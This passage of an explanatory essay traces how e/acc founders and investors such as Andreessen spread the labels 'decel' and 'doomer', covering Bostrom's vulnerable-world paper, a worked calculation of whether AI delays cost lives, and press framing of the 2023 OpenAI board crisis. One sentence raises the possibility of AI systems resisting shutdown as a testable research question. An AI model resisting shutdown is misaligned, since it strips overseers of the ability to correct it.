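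People can also want a delay without asking anyone to enforce it. A company can postpone its own release, or researchers can agree among themselves to wait. But advocates do often turn to governments, which is the strongest part of Jezos's case. The New Atlantis quotes an open letter, published less than three weeks after the Twitter conversation, that called for a pause in training the most powerful models and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. Its signers were asking for some control, whatever they thought of control in general.

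Elon Musk signed the letter within a month of the Twitter conversation in which Jezos had held him up as a model accelerationist. Jezos had described Musk as wanting to take civilisation to the stars and fixing the culture that stood in the way. The TechCrunch passage that Cambridge Dictionary quotes to illustrate "decel" presents Musk and the other signatories as decels who still want to build new AI and "just want to be more careful about it".

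Acceleration can also concentrate power. In the same conversation, Bayeslord said that if better models needed much more computing power, the next couple of years would bring more centralisation, because only a few companies could afford to build them. He didn't count this against acceleration, and he hoped that open publication of models would have the opposite effect. Still, people who dislike concentrated power can't assume that going faster will reduce it. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* turns the charge of authoritarianism against e/acc, arguing that the movement puts human dignity below a technological future it calls inevitable. If this is meant as a claim about what accelerationists want, it has the same weakness as Jezos's argument, since people can believe that something is inevitable without wishing to force it on anybody.

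### Three explanations of what decels want

The speakers in March 2023 agreed that decels were wrong but explained their views differently. Jezos attributed them to self-interest. Decels "aren't builders", he said, so they would rather divide existing wealth than see it grow, and they could only do that if things moved slowly enough to stay under their control.

Amjad thought rationalists wanted a world government to provide the structure they missed in their experimental private lives, which had unusual arrangements for sex and family. This psychological explanation is hard to take seriously as an argument, because it would apply to any unconventional person who favours any law and has no bearing on the law's merits. He also said that Kaczynski, who wanted to destroy industrial society, was at least more honest than modern elites who wanted to keep it and control its resources.

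Bayeslord mostly accused decels of hubris. He thought they sincerely believed they had found the right framework for saving the future, which he considered far too complicated for any framework. Planning might work for tomorrow, and perhaps for next week, but he found it "laughable" to write rules for thousands or millions of years. This is a much better objection than the other two because it doesn't require guessing at motives, and an AI safety advocate could answer it. The usual answer is that a pause is an admission of ignorance rather than a plan for a million years. Because "decel" covered all three accusations, a listener couldn't tell whether someone given the label was supposed to be greedy, damaged or merely overconfident.

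Andreessen said the idea of thinkers in San Francisco or Oxford working out the best path for civilisation and then imposing it reminded him of communism. He told the story of Lenin, who spent many years writing articles that few people read, until a collapsing country and German money gave him his chance. He concluded that people should beware of "scribblers" with a complete philosophy, and of governments that back them. The warning is reasonable, although the founders of e/acc also had a fairly complete philosophy and a wealthy listener in Andreessen.

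### Bayeslord and "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis"

The Bostrom paper that had alarmed Bayeslord seemed more realistic to him after the pandemic, when governments had shown how much they could restrict. By then Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, was putting large sums into American politics. In Bayeslord's paraphrase, the paper recommended a "global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government". (A panopticon is a prison in which the guards can watch any inmate at any time.)

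In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey rather than black because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Every physics student would eventually have known how, and a few murderous ones could have destroyed a great many cities.

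His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By "devastation" he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

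Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them well enough to prevent any such act, or establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise. To show how the policing might work, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to a computer. If the computer detects suspicious behaviour, a "freedom officer" checks and may send a drone. Watching everyone on Earth would cost about $140 a person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

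So Bayeslord didn't imagine the panopticon or the world government. He was wrong that the paper recommends them. Bostrom says it "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and he names some of the dangers himself: surveillance could help despots resist rebellion, and a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. What he claims is that the possibility of a black ball is one substantial reason in favour of such powers, to be weighed against the others. ("Predictive policing" was a small slip, too. Bostrom's phrase is "preventive policing", though he does mention locking people up in advance as an extreme measure that frightened governments might try.)

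But Bayeslord's reading is easy to understand. Bostrom says he wrote almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because people already know them, and he spends many pages on the need for it. He also argues that governments might have to build the surveillance system before any particular danger appeared, since there could be only days to react. The paper's tone can reasonably leave readers with the impression that he would like to see some of this built. The Next Web (2019) summed up the four options as stopping Google, getting everyone to agree on morals, creating a surveillance state and setting up a world government, but noted that Bostrom wasn't endorsing the view as correct.

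The paper is hard to reconcile with Jezos's claim that slowing down and seeking control are the same goal. Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising" and says that achieving one would itself be an existential catastrophe. He discusses surveillance and global governance as ways to make continued technological development safe, so in his scheme control is mostly an alternative to slowing down. He does favour holding back especially dangerous inventions, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, but he also favours speeding up protective ones, such as better disease monitoring, so "decel" describes only part of his position.

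Bayeslord also had allies he may not have expected. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world was becoming as vulnerable as Bostrom feared and warned about relying too heavily on governance. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether we must assume technology will keep advancing. Someone who takes that second objection further could prefer holding back a dangerous technology to watching everybody. That person would be a decel because of the same fear of the panopticon that made Bayeslord an accelerationist.

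### What the founders wanted the words to do

Jezos said that e/acc was meant to spread optimism. On diyhpl.us, he said that mathematicians and physicists can fall into a "doomer rabbit hole" and conclude that nothing matters because the universe will eventually run down. He said he had been in one himself until an account of where life and intelligence were heading got him out. "Doomer" here is close to its older meaning of a person who has lost hope, and has little to do with AI.

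He then applied it to friends who had read "too much lesswrong or yud" (Eliezer Yudkowsky) and become depressed about the future. He said they were very able people who could have been building things. He also said he had heard of friends who had killed themselves. This account is second-hand, and he gave no details connecting the deaths to anything they had read, but there is no reason to doubt that he was worried about people he knew. He called the cheerful culture he wanted to spread among them a weapon of "memetic warfare", meaning a contest between ideas that spread from person to person.

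"Decel" was also meant to mock. Jezos remembered "ripping on" what he called the "hallmonitor complex", after the pupils who keep order in American school corridors. "Decel" shares its style of humour with the name e/acc.

These two purposes are hard to reconcile. Someone who has lost hope after reading an argument about AI needs a reason to think the argument is wrong, and calling him a doomercel doesn't give him one. The insult might still work on other people. A newcomer to Silicon Valley who hears that only losers worry about AI may never read the argument. That would spare him some misery, but it would also leave him badly informed if the argument is right.

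Bayeslord said that the founders were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, so they stated some principles and trusted that the right people would understand. They discovered that this vagueness also gave critics less to attack. "Decel" had the same advantage, because it let people assume the conclusion of the four-step argument about variety and control without defending each step.

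At this point the two sides were hostile but still fairly sociable. Jezos mentioned parties where e/acc supporters and effective altruists had interesting conversations. When Andreessen asked what might turn the dispute violent, Bayeslord disavowed "any and all physical violence in the name of e/acc". He also thought that goading effective altruists and "AI doomer people" about violence could be unhealthy. Andreessen was more worried about the other side, arguing that a person who truly believed the world was ending would do anything to prevent it. He had been prominent in technology during Kaczynski's bombing campaign, and said he had not opened physical mail since.

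Amjad thought the accelerationists were losing the contest for public attention. The story of an AI that escapes control was familiar from old myths and famous films, while e/acc was "still kind of a nerdy thing". He wanted a catchy idea to counter the fear that AI would kill everyone, and Bayeslord agreed that they didn't have one. Bayeslord expected that people would be persuaded mostly by using ChatGPT, since those who wrote emails with it every day would find it hard to see it as a robot with red eyes.

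## How venture capitalists took up the two words

Beff Jezos and Bayeslord's late-night conversations on Twitter began with a handful of listeners. By December 2023, according to The Free Press, the two were holding them a few times a week for audiences of up to 10,000. Some investors with large followings also joined, and they helped spread the founders' vocabulary.

### Talks, profiles and podcasts

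The best known of these investors was Marc Andreessen, who helped create an early web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. When he joined the founders' Twitter talk in early March 2023, he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" but wasn't sure whether he was a full effective accelerationist. About a week later, both founders debated AI safety on Moment of Zen, a podcast co-hosted by Erik Torenberg, in the episode *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Andreessen recommended the episode on Twitter the same day.

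The musician Grimes worried about this kind of attention. She joined the founders for a Twitter talk on 12 March, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023). The New Atlantis quotes her as warning them that month that they were "freaking people out" and causing people at non-profits to push for regulation. "Powerful people are watching this," she said.

Supporters could show their loyalty by adding "e/acc" to their names or profiles on Twitter, which became X that July. A tag in a display name appears beside everything its owner posts, so it advertises the movement even when the post is about something else. By early September, The Irish Times (2023) had reported the tag on the profiles of Andreessen and Garry Tan. Tan runs Y Combinator, which gives start-ups money and training in return for shares.

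Nadia Asparouhova writes in The New Atlantis that e/acc had also caught the attention of Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the note-taking company Notion; Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of the software company Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official. She says some of the people on her list used the tag but doesn't say which. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't call himself e/acc, though Roose reports that he once joked to Jezos, "you cannot out-accelerate me".

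Mollman reported that Silicon Valley figures who put "e/acc" in their profiles, including Andreessen and Tan, often criticised "decels", above all people who wanted to slow AI down for safety's sake. Andreessen was also posting in e/acc's language that November, when, as Lichtenberg (2023) described, OpenAI's board fired Altman.

Both words took on broader meanings as they spread. Asparouhova describes "decels" as people with a passive, overly cautious approach to the future, and suggests that in technology they would be Big Tech employees who chase promotions. The Free Press calls many large technology companies "natural doomers" because innovation threatens their businesses. A company can fear competitors without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe, so this use of "doomer" has almost nothing to do with Eliezer Yudkowsky's beliefs.

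Investors also invited the founders onto their podcasts. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist, interviewed Jezos under his real name in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Lonsdale presented e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to "the degrowth and doomer movements", which in his view sow distrust of technology. He thought gloomy science fiction had made people pessimistic about progress. Degrowth is the idea that rich countries should produce and consume less. Many AI safety advocates don't want this, but a listener who learned the word "doomer" from Lonsdale could easily have assumed that they did.

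### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words, on 6 June 2023. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington. The essay uses "doomer" or "doomers" seven times and "doomerism" once. It doesn't use "decel" or "e/acc", although the phrase "authoritarian hall monitors" recalls the "hallmonitor complex" that Jezos had mocked in March.

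Andreessen applies "doomer" to people with quite different worries. He begins with those who think AI will kill everyone, then adds a "kind of doomer" who worries about hate speech and misinformation, and later "automation-kills-jobs doomers". He also takes seriously the risk that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but he doesn't call anyone a doomer for worrying about it.

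In his main argument about the politics of AI, Andreessen compares the technology's critics to "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983 to explain why some regulations attract an odd mix of supporters. Andreessen uses the example of Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their lawful competitors.

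According to Andreessen, the Baptists in AI are people who really believe that it threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are heads of AI companies who want rules that start-ups and open-source developers can't afford to follow. The Baptists argue for a law in public, but he says the bootleggers usually win because they know what they want from the details. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took over the law and are now much larger.

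This is a good reason to ask who could afford to comply with a proposed AI law. It isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and Andreessen accepts that bootleggers can exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". If they are right, having no law leaves everyone in danger, and a law that is hard to exploit would be better. For example, a government could apply its rules only to the few companies that train the largest models.

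Andreessen then stretches the idea of a bootlegger. He says that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably one, and that professional AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers". But a bootlegger profits when a law removes his competitors, and a safety researcher's salary doesn't depend on that. Researchers do have some interest in people staying worried, but hardly anyone can study a danger full-time without being paid. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published a hostile annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links meant to show critics taking money to attack AI. He found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI and some causes for concern.

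Andreessen says that he should also consider the critics' arguments on their merits. He calls the fear that AI will kill us a "category error" because AI isn't alive and so has no more goals than a toaster. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still plays to win. AI safety advocates worry about what a system does, whether or not it has feelings. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen, who insists that AI is only code, promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love".

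Andreessen also objects that the doomers' position is unscientific because nobody can say what would disprove it. This is a fairer complaint, since it's hard to test a claim about a system that nobody has built. Researchers can test parts of the argument, though, such as whether today's systems ever resist being shut down.

Andreessen also calls the AI risk movement an apocalypse cult. To support this, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with phrases such as "AI risk doomers" inserted in brackets. With small changes, the definition would also fit people who expect AI to cure all diseases and bring what he calls "a material utopia".

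He proposes that companies large and small build AI as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers for open-source developers. Governments would help use AI for defence, and the United States would make sure it beat China, whose victory he calls the greatest risk.

The business press quickly picked up Marc Andreessen's terms. SiliconANGLE (2023) explained the Baptists and bootleggers on the day the essay appeared. The next morning, a Fortune headline described him as attacking "doomers" (Gordon, 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*). Andreessen discussed the essay on Twitter with Anton Troynikov, who runs an AI database company, and the podcast Moment of Zen then released the conversation as *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World*. An outline on the blog Podium, apparently of the same talk, lists Jezos among the questioners.

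### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen followed the essay with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). It is closer to e/acc than the June essay, but in about 5,200 words Andreessen never uses "doomer", "decel" or "e/acc". He uses "deceleration" twice, and once uses "accelerationism" to mean the deliberate speeding up of technology. His insults are mostly older words, such as "Communists and Luddites".

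Andreessen doesn't hide the influence of e/acc's founders. His list of "patron saints" begins with the Twitter names of Jezos and Bayeslord, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, and he praises "embracing variance", as Jezos had in March. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later described the manifesto as a formal statement of views that technology executives and "Twitter shitposters" already held. He may have left out the slang because he was writing for people who didn't know it, but that is a guess.

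A section called "The Enemy" describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and life. Andreessen says the campaign has used names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". His other enemies include stagnation, central planning, monopolies and the precautionary principle, which favours holding back a technology until there is good evidence that it's safe. He also condemns experts who are "playing God with everyone else's lives". Fortune (2023) said this criticism would amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley for the past couple of decades.

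Andreessen groups deceleration with de-growth and depopulation, and calls them a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death. This is close to the opposite of what an AI safety advocate wants, though it may describe other people. Someone who asks for a pause because she thinks AI might kill everyone is trying to prevent deaths. She could be wrong about how dangerous AI is, but that wouldn't mean she places little value on human life.

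Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also says that people who hold these ideas are full of resentment, bitterness and rage, and need help to escape from a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". This description closely resembles the miserable Doomer of the 4chan cartoon, though he does not use the word here.

James Pethokoukis, who writes in favour of faster economic growth, said in Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he couldn't find a word in the manifesto to disagree with. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein also wants more growth, but he criticised the manifesto. Mollman quotes him calling such "reactionary futurism" "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". Klein thought that so much contempt for the rest of society would turn people against growth.

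### Does slowing AI down cost lives?

The manifesto's most serious accusation is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen says that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, among other causes. If somebody stops that AI from existing, he considers the deaths it would have prevented "a form of murder".

404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* takes Andreessen's sentence to be about regulation. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay by the technology critic Molly White, takes him to mean that people who want guardrails on technology are no better than murderers. The sentence is about preventing AI from existing, which some regulations don't do. But Andreessen says "any deceleration", so anyone whose safety rule delays a life-saving system would seem to be guilty of murder by his reasoning.

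Andreessen is right that delays can have victims. If a medicine would save 10,000 people a year and arrives two years late, about 20,000 people die who could have lived. Nobody knows their names, so a regulator can easily forget them. He thinks the same thing happened with nuclear power, when excessive caution kept it from replacing dirtier sources of energy.

To find out whether a delay costs lives on balance, we also have to count the lives it might save. Suppose that the delayed AI would have saved *L* lives a year, that the delay lasts *d* years, and that *N* people are alive. Suppose also that the delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by Δ*p*. Then the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

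Δ*p* × *N* > *L* × *d*.

About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. The table shows how much a delay would have to lower the probability of extinction to break even. In the bottom row, AI would have prevented every death, which is the most favourable case for Andreessen.

| Share of all deaths that the AI would prevent | Six-month delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
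| 50% | 0.2 percentage points | 3.8 percentage points |
| 100% | 0.4 percentage points | 7.5 percentage points |

People could agree with Andreessen about how many lives AI would save and still disagree about a pause, depending on how likely they thought extinction was. For someone who put the risk at one in three, as Scott Alexander did, a six-month pause would be worth it even if it removed only a small part of that risk. Someone who put the risk at 1% might accept a six-month pause but reject a ten-year one. Jezos, who thought the risk was practically zero, would reject both.

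So his claim depends on the risk being very small, or on a delay doing very little to reduce it. If researchers don't use the extra time to make AI safer, a pause only postpones the danger. And if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, a pause could increase it, which is roughly Andreessen's argument about China. An AI safety advocate who wants a delay has to explain what people would do with it and how to make everyone take part.

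The benefits lost to a pause also depend on which AI it delays. A pause in training the largest general models needn't stop a hospital from using a small program that finds tumours. Some benefits might not come sooner even without a pause, because a new medicine still has to go through clinical trials however quickly an AI designs it. But even a narrow pause would delay cures that only the most advanced systems could find, if there are any.

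The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction far worse. It also equates a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction with many nearly certain deaths. Accelerationists can fairly object that nobody can measure a change of 0.02 percentage points, and that people could use such numbers to justify almost any restriction.

Even if a delay causes more deaths than it prevents, "murder" is the wrong word. A man who stops an ambulance because he believes the bridge ahead is about to collapse isn't trying to kill the patient, so he isn't a murderer, even if the bridge turns out to be sound and the patient dies. By Andreessen's standard, delaying AI is murder if the AI would have saved people. The same standard would make his own side murderers if they released AI early and it killed people, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether it will save people or kill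 them.

### Sincere belief and financial interest

The investors may have been enthusiastic because they sincerely thought stagnation was a greater danger than AI. In diyhpl.us' transcript of the March talk, Andreessen says the main problem since the 1970s has been too little change. He thought slow growth had greatly reduced people's welfare and made politics worse, because people who can't expect more for everyone fight over what there is.

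These ideas were common in technology circles well before ChatGPT. Asparouhova traces them partly to the economist Tyler Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, and partly to the public's anger at technology companies in the later 2010s, which left many engineers ashamed of their work. She also points out that many people drawn to e/acc didn't work on AI. The Free Press interviewed one of them, Augustus Doricko, whose start-up seeds clouds to make rain. Andreessen's manifesto has long passages on nuclear energy and population growth, which suggests that it wasn't written only to promote AI companies.

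The other explanation is money. Andreessen Horowitz backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to figures from The Information cited by TIME. Tan invested in Jezos's company, Extropic, which raised $14.1 million in its first large funding round. Andreessen ends his June essay by saying he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. A critic at Disconnect noted that the firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and suggested that it needed a new story after the crash.

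Venture capitalists have a particular reason to dislike regulation, since costly rules hurt start-ups most. Andreessen wrote his essay just as Washington was considering what to do about AI, and his firm later helped pay for campaign groups that opposed strict rules. Andreessen and Casado (2023) said in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, their summary of the essay, that the free market should decide AI's future.

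Andreessen answers the charge of greed by citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value. If that holds for AI, the public has much more to gain from it than investors do. But 2% of an enormous sum, divided among a few people, would still give them a strong reason to want AI soon.

Both explanations are probably true. Andreessen's views on growth are too broad and consistent to be just a sales pitch for AI, but his financial interests may still have influenced which arguments he found convincing and how harshly he described people who disagreed. White asks why the philosophies that catch on in Silicon Valley so often suit people who are getting rich. This can happen without anyone lying, because investors are more likely to repeat an idea that they both believe and profit from. Readers would do better to check the arguments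 than to apply Andreessen's rule about people who are "paid to be doomers", which would also require them to discount what he says about AI.

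## How the OpenAI board crisis put the labels in the press

Fortune used "doomers" in a headline in June 2023, but "decel" and "doomer" reached many more readers that November, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired Sam Altman. In the announcement on Friday 17 November, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023).

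OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a non-profit board controlled the company. The board's duty was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to make money for investors. Four directors remained after the firing: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on security and technology at Georgetown University.

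Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours. The board put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge, then replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. By Wednesday 22 November, Fortune (2023) was reporting Altman's return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed on the board.

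### Posts about a doomer coup

Since the board had explained so little, people on X offered their own explanations. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* quotes the technology reporter Kara Swisher, who wrote on Friday night that the company's profit-seeking side and its more cautious non-profit side "were at odds". One of her sources called the firing a "coup", and another thought it was the right move.

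Effective accelerationists were much surer of what had happened. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* quotes Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, who said eight hours after the firing that "We really are at war now" and called the firing a "doomer terrorist opening salvo". An account run by an Elon Musk fan posted, "The doomers won."

On Saturday afternoon Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the founder of General Fabrication. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reports that Parlmer told "Doomer people" they had "shot [their] shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that sane people would now want nothing to do with them. Beff Jezos replied that this had always been the doomers' plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He advised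 his followers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined".

Jezos was now using "doomer" as a reason to keep people off company boards. The investor David Sacks went further. He wanted founders and investors with "skin in the game" to replace OpenAI's directors, and he wanted the non-profit to become an ordinary company. Someone could want these changes for reasons unrelated to doomers, but the claim that doomers had staged a coup was a strong argument for them.

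Mike Solana, who writes the newsletter Pirate Wires, published the most elaborate version, *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, just after Altman's return. He blamed "a handful of decel cult members" who had taken over the non-profit to save the world from an evil AI god, and called Toner "the decel queen of darkness".

But Solana had some doubts about his own side. A friend who worked on a rival AI model had told him, "I guess it's decels vs Microsoft," and called that insane. Solana thought Microsoft was probably the better choice, but he wondered why people who feared concentrated power had cheered for one of the world's largest corporations.

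### How the press explained the words

Journalists didn't know why Altman had been fired, and many used the quarrel between accelerationists and doomers to explain it. The earliest example found is Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, published on Saturday 18 November. They presented the quarrel as part of "one leading early theory" and said the exact cause was still unclear. They counted Altman as an accelerationist because he had compared AI to the computer in Star Trek. They put Musk "foremost among the doomers", although Jezos had held him up as a model accelerationist in March. They also described worries about lost jobs and disinformation as a "semi-doomer complaint". Lichtenberg's article about Andreessen, published the next day, used the same two camps and had "doomer" in the headline.

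Also on Sunday, The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) called the two sides "doomers" and "boomers". The second label was confusing because "boomer" already meant someone born in the decades after the Second World War. A presenter who used the pair in NPR's *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* had to tell listeners that she didn't mean baby boomers. Her guest, David Kiron of MIT Sloan Management Review, described doomers as people who worry about misuse, technical problems and a decline in human creativity, but didn't mention extinction.

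The Economist also argued that the two camps had different commercial interests. It said doomers tended to be rich companies with an early lead that kept their models private, while boomers were more often smaller firms that were trying to catch up and preferred open-source software. It pointed out that companies had backed a statement about the risk of extinction without pausing their own work. If these companies were doomers, many doomers were not decels, because they were developing powerful AI about as fast as anyone.

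Dan Shipper, who runs the business newsletter Every, explained the labels "accels" and "decels" that Sunday but rejected them. In *Sam Altman Is Dead. Long Live Sam Altman* (2023), he said that Sutskever could hardly be a decelerationist, because he had bet his career on neural networks when most people had given up on them. Shipper thought the real conflict was between people from research, such as Sutskever, and people from start-ups, such as Altman and Brockman. He admitted that he didn't know why the board had acted, but he expected the episode to make AI safety harder to defend because its supporters "now look foolish".

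On Monday the technology site TechCrunch introduced its readers to "decels", describing them as "often denizens of the tech world, too". London's Evening Standard ran an explainer called "What is a decel?", which quoted Noah Smith's essay about doomers. By the end of the week the fashion and culture magazine Dazed had published its own explainer, *Doomer vs Accelerationist* (Waite, 2023). In December the business channel CNBC published a primer on "e/acc vs. decels", which NBC Chicago also ran under the title *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*.

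These outlets used the words for somewhat different groups:

| Source | Word | Meaning given | People placed in the camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 18 November | Doomers | AI could "rebel against its maker" | Musk |
| The Economist, 19 November | Doomers | Unchecked AI is an existential risk, so governments should regulate it more strictly | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic |
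| Every, 19 November | Decels | They favour "stopping or slowing down progress for safety reasons" | Nobody at OpenAI |
| TechCrunch, 20 November | Decels | They want to build AI more carefully | Musk and other signers of the March 2023 pause letter |
| NPR, during the crisis | Doomers | AI will bring misuse and "undesirable" social effects | Nobody by name |
| Waite, 24 November | Doomers | They have "a high p(doom)" | Shear |
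| NBC Chicago, December | Decels | AI's future is "risky and unpredictable", so progress should slow down | The directors who fired Altman, by implication |

Altman did not fit neatly into either camp. Fortune's reporters classed him as an accelerationist, while The Economist described him as sympathetic to both sides. The technology critic David Gerard, a scornful opponent of the rationalists, called him "an AI doomer — just not as much as the others" in *Pivot to AI*. Each view had some evidence behind it, since Altman had warned governments about AI while releasing new products as quickly as he could.

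Waite reproduces an August 2023 post in which Shear wrote "I'm a doomer" and, in the same sentence, said he was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. So the board had put a self-described doomer in charge, which seemed to confirm the accelerationists' story. But when Altman came back three days later, Shear said he was "deeply pleased" and called it the route that "maximized safety", which he would hardly have said if he had joined a coup to stop Altman.

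CNBC's primer quotes Christine Parthemore, a former Pentagon official who fits neither camp. On most definitions she shares the doomers' fear of a catastrophe, because she was worried that AI could cause deaths on a huge scale if governments used it to oversee nuclear weapons. But she is certainly not a decel, since she also said that "Slowing down is not part of the solution set."

None of the writers in the table explained that the words were usually insults. Some put them in quotation marks or wrote "sometimes called", from which readers could tell that a word was new but not that it was rude. Dodds did better by explaining that "doomerism" was the accelerationists' name for other people's fears, and Roose also made their scorn clear.

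This omission made "e/acc vs. decels" look like a fair pair of names, although effective accelerationists had chosen their own name and used "decel" to mock their opponents. "Doomer" was a little fairer, since people such as Shear used it to describe themselves.

Some readers objected to the debate itself. Gina Helfrich, who manages a programme on technology and ethics at the University of Edinburgh, complained in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’* that both sides believed AGI was close. She disagreed and thought regulators should deal with harms that AI was already causing, a view that neither label described.

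### Did the board fire Altman over safety?

Journalists had reasons to suspect a dispute over safety. Lichtenberg and Ivanova noted that a well-placed source had told Bloomberg about clashes between Altman and the directors over how fast to develop AI and how to reduce its potential harm. Current and former employees told Roose that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive about starting new products. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought that The Atlantic's reporting "strongly supports" the theory that people at OpenAI had fallen out over speed and caution. An opinion piece in The Daily Beast blamed the firing on "AI doomerism".

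Toner and McCauley also had ties to effective altruism. Solana noted that both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and that McCauley was on the British board of an effective altruist foundation. Citing The New York Times, he added that Toner had told an OpenAI executive after the firing that the company's destruction would fulfil her mission as a director. If she said something like that, she put the non-profit's mission above the company's survival, as OpenAI's structure allowed, but the remark doesn't show why she had voted to remove Altman. She and McCauley held only two of the six board seats before the firing.

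OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff during the crisis that the board's decision to fire Altman had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and called it "a breakdown in communication". Solana quoted this message in the same article in which he blamed the decels, and joked that the board had changed history because Altman was "a bad texter".

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published the following March, the old board's decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. The lawyers attributed it to a loss of trust in Altman. They also found that the old board had acted hastily, without giving him a chance to respond, and that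 his conduct "did not mandate removal".

This is strong evidence against the coup story, but it comes from a company that had already rehired Altman and had good reason to treat the affair as a personal falling-out. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Still, the summary is partly favourable to the people who fired him, since the lawyers concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately described its reasons.

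The directors' own accounts give safety a larger role than the summary does. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that a company's self-governance can't reliably survive "the pressure of profit incentives". Business Insider reported that they stood by their decision. Fast Gamers quotes them as writing that Altman's long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols".

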